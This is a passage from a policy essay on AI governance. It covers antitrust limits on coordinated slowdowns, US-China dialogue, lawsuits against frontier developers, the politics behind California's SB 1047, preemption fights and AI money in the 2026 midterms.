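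### Companies that want to slow down together

By late September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reported in October that he wanted developers to "pace the frontier" together, but said this could breach antitrust law and would require a "narrow waiver" from the government.

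Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit the quantity or quality of what they produce, because such agreements usually hurt customers. An agreement between AI companies to delay their next models looks much the same, and the companies could not easily defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public, but the Court held, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. By October 2026 a plaintiff had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to reduce "the rate at which those products improve".

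The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29 might help a little. Along with its controls and audits, it commits the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety suggested that this commitment could be the most important part of the accord if it worked as the waiver Amodei had asked for.

The accord probably can't do all of that. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). A friendly administration can decline to prosecute antitrust cases, but states and private plaintiffs can also bring them, and a judge wouldn't have to defer to a two-page accord. Meetings about how to test a model are also much safer legally than meetings about when to release one. The developers' forums in the first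 draft of SB 1047 had the same limit.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that reducing the risks would take liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions. The accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law. But Wiblin says Trump opposes pacing frontier AI development, and Trump can veto a bill that requires it.

A statute that sets the same limit for every developer would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. This is an underrated argument for regulation in a race, since companies that want to slow down may be unable to lawfully agree to do so on their own.

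### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Limits on American companies would be easier to defend if China accepted similar ones. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety at a summit in Beijing in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. By September 29, the center was reporting that the two countries had begun a dialogue on AI. At that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping spoke about the need to address AI's risks, including loss of control. Transformer reported the speech and cited a Reuters story that China was considering restrictions on models with advanced capabilities.

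These are signs of interest, but they don't yet show restraint. A dialogue can help states meet two of the conditions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe set for norms between them, a shared definition of the problem and agreed limits. Chips that report their location and inspectors might handle monitoring. MAIM is one rather frightening proposal for punishing violations.

The incentives give some reason for hope. Transformer expects China to stop releasing the weights of its best models once they could be used for serious cyberattacks, because the attacks would threaten China too. Governments can share an interest in keeping such tools from criminals without trusting each other, though they would need much more trust to stop building the tools for themselves.

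### A lawsuit against further development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, a kind of warning that had few consequences for executives in 2023.

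Within about two months, then, some of the same companies faced one suit for supposedly agreeing to slow down and another for not stopping.

An order against all five companies would keep any of them from falling behind the other four, which a company can't avoid by pausing alone. It also wouldn't require a private agreement. But the plaintiffs have a difficult case. California's unfair competition law lets courts order a business to stop a practice, but since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that the practice cost it money or property. That is hard to show when the main harm hasn't happened. A judge would also have to define which models are too advanced, which SB 1047's drafters struggled to do with two thresholds and ten rounds of amendments. The order also wouldn't stop developers in China.

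### Data centers, and whether to stop or to lead

By then, many communities had turned against data centers, and voters restricted or rejected them in dozens of local and state ballots that November. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* warned that this opposition may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If some states block construction, companies will build in others, and under a national ban they would have strong reasons to build abroad. More efficient algorithms can also make models more capable without new computing power. AI might become dangerous before a shortage of data centers slows it down. CAIS concluded that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on the development process itself.

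This is the structural argument applied to buildings. A limit that covers only some competitors moves the activity elsewhere.

The same newsletter describes a dispute among people who want to reduce AI risk. Some want to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities, while others want to keep the developers they consider most responsible in the lead. For states, *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects both approaches: a moratorium because nobody could enforce it, and a monopoly because rivals would not tolerate it. Its alternative, MAIM, relies on the threat of sabotage, so it isn't available to companies, which can't lawfully sabotage one another's data centers.

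The model by Armstrong and colleagues, *Racing to the Precipice*, helps to show what a lead is worth. Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ and choosing safety level s. The other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It gains by doing so if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), its expected payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most:

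s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60 percent. A leader with better intentions who insisted on more safety than the lead allows would lose to a less careful rival.

Helping a responsible company can therefore work, but only if its lead is large or its rivals don't much mind losing. Large leads have been hard to keep, as DeepSeek showed with R1. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it feared what less careful rivals would do.

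## Why advocates backed rules on models

In 2024 the CAIS Action Fund could not arrange a treaty or a pact between companies, but it could work with a state senator who wanted to write a law. Hendrycks was still worried about the AI race. In 2023 he had told Time that competitive pressures were the largest risk factor, and that he hoped governments or international institutions would deal with them. A California bill could do almost nothing about competition between armed forces, which he expected to be the most dangerous kind. He thought an international AI arms race would have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity.

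There are at least six possible explanations for why his organization backed one anyway. Several could be true at once, but each should have left different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| A state can't make treaties or govern armed forces | The sponsors said they preferred federal or international action but didn't expect it |
| A compute threshold is easy to define and had a federal precedent | The drafters copied the number and gave clarity as their reason |
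| A bill needs an identifiable party with duties | Sponsors tried to write broader duties and found nobody to assign them to |
| A narrow bill can hold a coalition together | Sponsors left out causes they cared about, and allies would have quit over a wider bill |
| CAIS divided its work between levels of government | It had a federal program against the race by 2024 |
| Funders or industry ties shaped the choice | Its positions followed the money |

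### What a state can do

CAIS backed the bill in response to a request from Senator Wiener, rather than working out the ideal remedy for a race and then looking for a legislature to pass it. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said in May 2024 on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, that Wiener had published an outline bill in 2023 and then asked the three sponsors to help him fill it in. Calvin said they gave technical advice, but Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Pirate Wires, a technology outlet hostile to the bill, wrote that the Action Fund had drafted it in all but name, but in both accounts the senator made the first approach.

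In August 2024 Calvin told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that federal rules would be much better, but that he didn't expect them soon. Congress had been promising a data privacy law for years and still hadn't passed one. Wiener agreed that Washington ought to handle AI but said Congress had a very poor record on technology (Hetzner, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, 2024). He also favored a statute because any president can change an executive order (Semafor, *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, 2024). President Trump did revoke Biden's order on AI in January 2025.

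States have broad power over the products that companies sell within their borders. Calvin's example was Proposition 12, a California ballot measure that bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small cages, even if the pigs were raised in another state. The pork industry sued, and the Supreme Court narrowly sided with California. Calvin thought the power of SB 1047 came more from the size of California's market than from the AI companies based there. This kind of law can apply to an AI model, which is enough like a product, but not to an AI race.

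Dean Ball, who appeared on the May podcast with Calvin, objected that the Chinese Communist Party wouldn't care about qualifying for an exemption under California law. When the same worry came up in August, Calvin answered that American companies said they were already taking most of these precautions while staying at the frontier. He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training. For the example model that cost $278 million, that would be about $3 million to $25 million.

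Calvin also conceded that some stronger level of regulation would require assurance that other countries would follow. SB 1047's requirements were light enough for one state to impose alone, but a law that seriously slowed developers down would have needed an international agreement, which California can't make.

The limits of state power only partly explain the choice. California could have based the duties on a company's revenue, as it partly did a year later, and no treaty prevented it from adopting the price rule that legislators removed.

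### A number and a defendant

The evidence about the compute threshold is clearer. Calvin said the sponsors used the same figure and the same three categories of risk as Biden's order. He compared the threshold to a speed limit, which is somewhat arbitrary but tells drivers what is allowed. If the law had instead covered any model that seemed dangerous, all things considered, startups would have had no idea whether it applied to them. The threshold would cover the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody could predict.

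He admitted that the threshold would miss some dangerous models. Wiener had added the $100 million condition partly to answer critics' complaints about startups, but it was also the clause that most exposed the bill to Newsom's objection about small models. Calvin also defended the condition on practical grounds, saying that if somebody could train a dangerous model for $10,000, it would spread regardless of California's liability law.

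The duties went well beyond the order's reporting rules, so the precedent for the number doesn't explain them. Calvin thought many people in the AI industry wrongly believed that ordinary negligence law didn't apply to software, and he wanted a statute to make clear that it did. He also liked liability because a company pays only if its model does harm. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, pointed out that safety testing costs money even if the risks aren't real. Calvin compared that cost to the cost of insuring a house that will probably never burn down.

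A law of this kind needs a defendant, and a developer is an obvious one. That may be why advocates backed rules on models, but the 2024 versions don't confirm it. None of them contained a duty to slow down that the sponsors then dropped because no one could be held responsible.

Calvin, the Action Fund's lawyer, called safety a collective action problem. He said that companies left to themselves would choose to make money and release products quickly, and that under that pressure they could easily forget their "loftier ideas." The *Overview* makes the same argument for a common standard. So Calvin thought the bill would do something about the race between companies, even though the letters to legislators hardly mentioned it.

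### A modest bill and a wide coalition

Calvin called SB 1047 "moderate, not maximal". He said it left other important subjects, including deepfakes, the future of work and racial bias in government systems, to other laws. In August he listed stronger measures that people in AI safety had proposed, including licenses, strict liability and government testing. The bill had none of these, which is some evidence that its backers saw it as a first step. But all three would have been stricter rules on the same developers, so the list doesn't show that the sponsors cut down a plan for ending the race to get a bill passed.

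It's less clear that the bill's narrow scope held the coalition together. After the veto, Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, published an account from anonymous supporters, who said that CalCompute was the idea of the economic justice group among the sponsors and that some kind of deal combined its wishes with those of the safety groups. Other allies had their own reasons for joining. The supporters listed by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action include the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. Ball observed that some of the actors who backed the bill dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk. Supporters like them would probably have been happy with a wider bill.

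A narrow bill did more to win over people in technology. Anthropic was neutral at first and asked for changes, partly because it was concerned that California might not be able to run the proposed Frontier Model Division well. Calvin thought this concern was partly fair, and said legislators also needed to save money during a severe budget deficit. They dropped the Division, and Anthropic then said the bill was good on balance. The search for industry support therefore helped remove the office that could have monitored the whole market.

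Calvin didn't think a failed bill would waste political capital. He compared campaigning to a muscle that grows with use, and noted that Wiener had needed about three attempts to pass a bill on car break-ins.

### The federal program

Much of what the CAIS Action Fund wants from the federal government is beyond the power of any state. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* include tighter export controls, a registry of the most advanced AI chips, and chips that stop working in countries where they aren't allowed. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, the organization recommended developing offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from dangerous projects (*CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*).

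Leaving products to the state and geopolitics to Washington looks sensible, but the advice was based on *Superintelligence Strategy*, which came out about five months after the veto. It therefore isn't evidence of what CAIS intended when the sponsors were drafting SB 1047. There is less evidence from 2024. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) reports that the Action Fund helped secure congressional funding for AI safety, which is federal work but doesn't restrain a race.

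The federal priorities also include safeguards against malicious use, whistleblower protection and customer checks. SB 1047 contained all three, so the Action Fund asked for similar rules at the state and federal levels. Some of its federal program would help the United States compete, since the Action Fund advised the administration to take measures "to maintain our edge in the AI race".

### Gray Swan, xAI and the funders

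In July 2024 Pirate Wires accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. He was promoting a bill that would require audits of large AI developers, and he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and had just launched publicly. Pirate Wires argued that he could profit from a market he had helped create, and that Gray Swan's tools might become the standard for judging which models were safe.

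Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits were like an accounting firm's, checking whether a company did what it said it did, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that a company might still buy Gray Swan's tools for the testing that an auditor would later check. That was a fair point, because the bill required testing as well as audits.

Later that month Gray Swan (2024) said that it had no position on SB 1047, that its business didn't depend on the bill, and that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. He stayed on as an unpaid adviser.

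The financial explanation doesn't fit the dates well. CAIS recommended audits and proof of a model's safety in 2023, a year before Gray Swan's launch, and Hendrycks kept supporting the bill after he gave up his stake. The critics were right that he shouldn't have held the stake while promoting the bill, but it's unlikely to be why he wanted rules on models.

Hendrycks's work for Elon Musk's company xAI is an odder case, because CAIS's newsletter had warned in 2023 that a new Musk company would probably increase competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then became xAI's safety adviser. He told Time that the warning still applied, but that xAI would be a leading company with or without him, and he would rather be there to make its systems safer. He took $1 a year and no equity. According to Alexander, Hendrycks says he turned down xAI equity worth $20 million. *Elon Musk's xAI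 safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he also began advising Scale AI, for $12 a year and again without equity. He took that role after the veto of SB 1047, so it has no bearing on the bill.

Musk endorsed the bill in August 2024, though he called it a tough call. xAI was building a huge computing cluster and would probably have had to comply too, which makes it less likely that he backed the bill to burden his rivals. Still, refusing money doesn't remove every kind of influence. In October 2025, Hendrycks praised Musk to Observer (2025), saying that no other AI company had officially supported the bill, but the sponsors' own list of supporters includes several startups that develop or use AI.

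CAIS's largest known funder, Open Philanthropy, could also have influenced its priorities. Pirate Wires puts the grants at around $10 million. A funder worried about catastrophes will tend to support groups that share that worry, which may help explain why CAIS worked on extreme risks rather than on problems such as bias in hiring. The funding doesn't explain why CAIS would choose a rule on models over one on races, since CAIS also published papers about races.

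### The fight over a modest bill

The loudest opponent of the bill was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, as did trade associations and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Alexander's sources thought that Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall campaign in 2021, may have mattered more than the firms that argued in public. More than 4,000 supporters phoned the governor's office in September. Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose neutral wording both sides had agreed on.

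Wiener said in late August that the latest amendments took account of many of the industry's concerns, according to Fortune (2024). Calvin found that the opposition got louder as the bill got weaker. He thought many opponents cared less about the bill's contents than about stopping the first law of its kind before other states copied it.

Share prices fit Alexander's view. He points out that four large AI stocks rose by about 0.5 percent on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law. If investors had expected it to cut the value of these companies by 3 percent, their shares should have risen about 1 percentage point more than the market after the veto. This test can't detect small costs, or costs to startups that aren't publicly traded, but it makes predictions of disaster for the industry hard to believe.

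### Preemption

After the veto, the industry and its allies in Congress pushed for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, to stop states from regulating AI at all. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump issued an executive order threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026).

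The Senate overwhelmingly rejected preemption, but that doesn't mean it supported safety rules. A senator could oppose preemption to protect a state's laws on deepfakes or children without having any opinion about frontier models.

Between those two events, Ball and another policy analyst, Anton Leicht, proposed that safety advocates accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI, even if that meant abandoning their allies on other issues. Leicht thought time was short because worries about children and jobs would soon overshadow worries about frontier models. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Shakeel Hashim argued from the same prediction that advocates would need those allies more than ever if frontier safety became a minor issue. He preferred a smaller trade, in which federal rules on frontier safety would replace only the state laws on that subject.

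One advantage of a narrow agenda is that it's easier to trade in this way, but that also makes other groups suspect that safety advocates will desert them.

### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, with money from Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules, and its backers include Anthropic, which gave $40 million to one of its groups, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

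| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules | Light federal rules |
| Reported spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |

These totals come from NDTV Profit (2026), which also reports that many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and little record on AI. The group's higher success rate is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of regulation. Public First backed Senator Wiener, who won and will enter the House in January.

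Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in June. The group spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

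In November the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that several winning Democrats, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who defeated the governor of Texas, had campaigned against data centers and the power of technology companies. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

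The results on data centers were even more lopsided. Voters backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 ballot questions with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules.

### Whether a broader bill had a chance

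Newsom vetoed even this modest bill, so a broader one that limited how fast companies could develop AI probably had no chance. It would have lost Anthropic's support, and the argument about China would have been much harder to answer.

SB 1047 had public support and passed both houses easily, but the governor vetoed it. If Calvin was right that opponents would have fought any first law, then narrowing the bill did little to win them over, and a wider bill might have gained allies without making its existing opponents much angrier. But a wider bill would also have made new opponents, because a law on hiring or automation affects thousands of ordinary employers who had no reason to care about SB 1047.

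After the veto, Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about extinction should join unions, actors and critics of disinformation behind one large AI bill. Ball urged them not to and suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. Alexander replied that SB 1047 was already the compromise and that he couldn't see which opponents a weaker bill would win over. Ball was partly right, since California passed a law on transparency and whistleblowers the next year. The midterms better support Wiblin's idea, because concerns about data centers, jobs and corporate power brought in voters whom a debate about compute thresholds would not have reached.

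Winning those voters would not necessarily weaken the race between AI companies. Campaigns against data centers have mostly been about noise, the environment and electricity bills. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more of them named corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration. A law that protected households from higher electricity bills could satisfy many of these voters and leave the companies racing as before. A limit on replacing workers would be closer to CAIS's concerns, because it would slow the handover to machines that Hendrycks and Critch both describe. A bill can cover many more subjects than SB 1047 did without addressing competition.

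The new Congress also faces a president who opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and emergency shutdown might attract that many votes. SB 1047 had versions of all three. He also suggests a law that would require companies to stop China from stealing their existing models before they train more powerful ones. It might pass because members of both parties want to beat China. It could also delay a developer's next model, which nothing in SB 1047's final text was designed to do.
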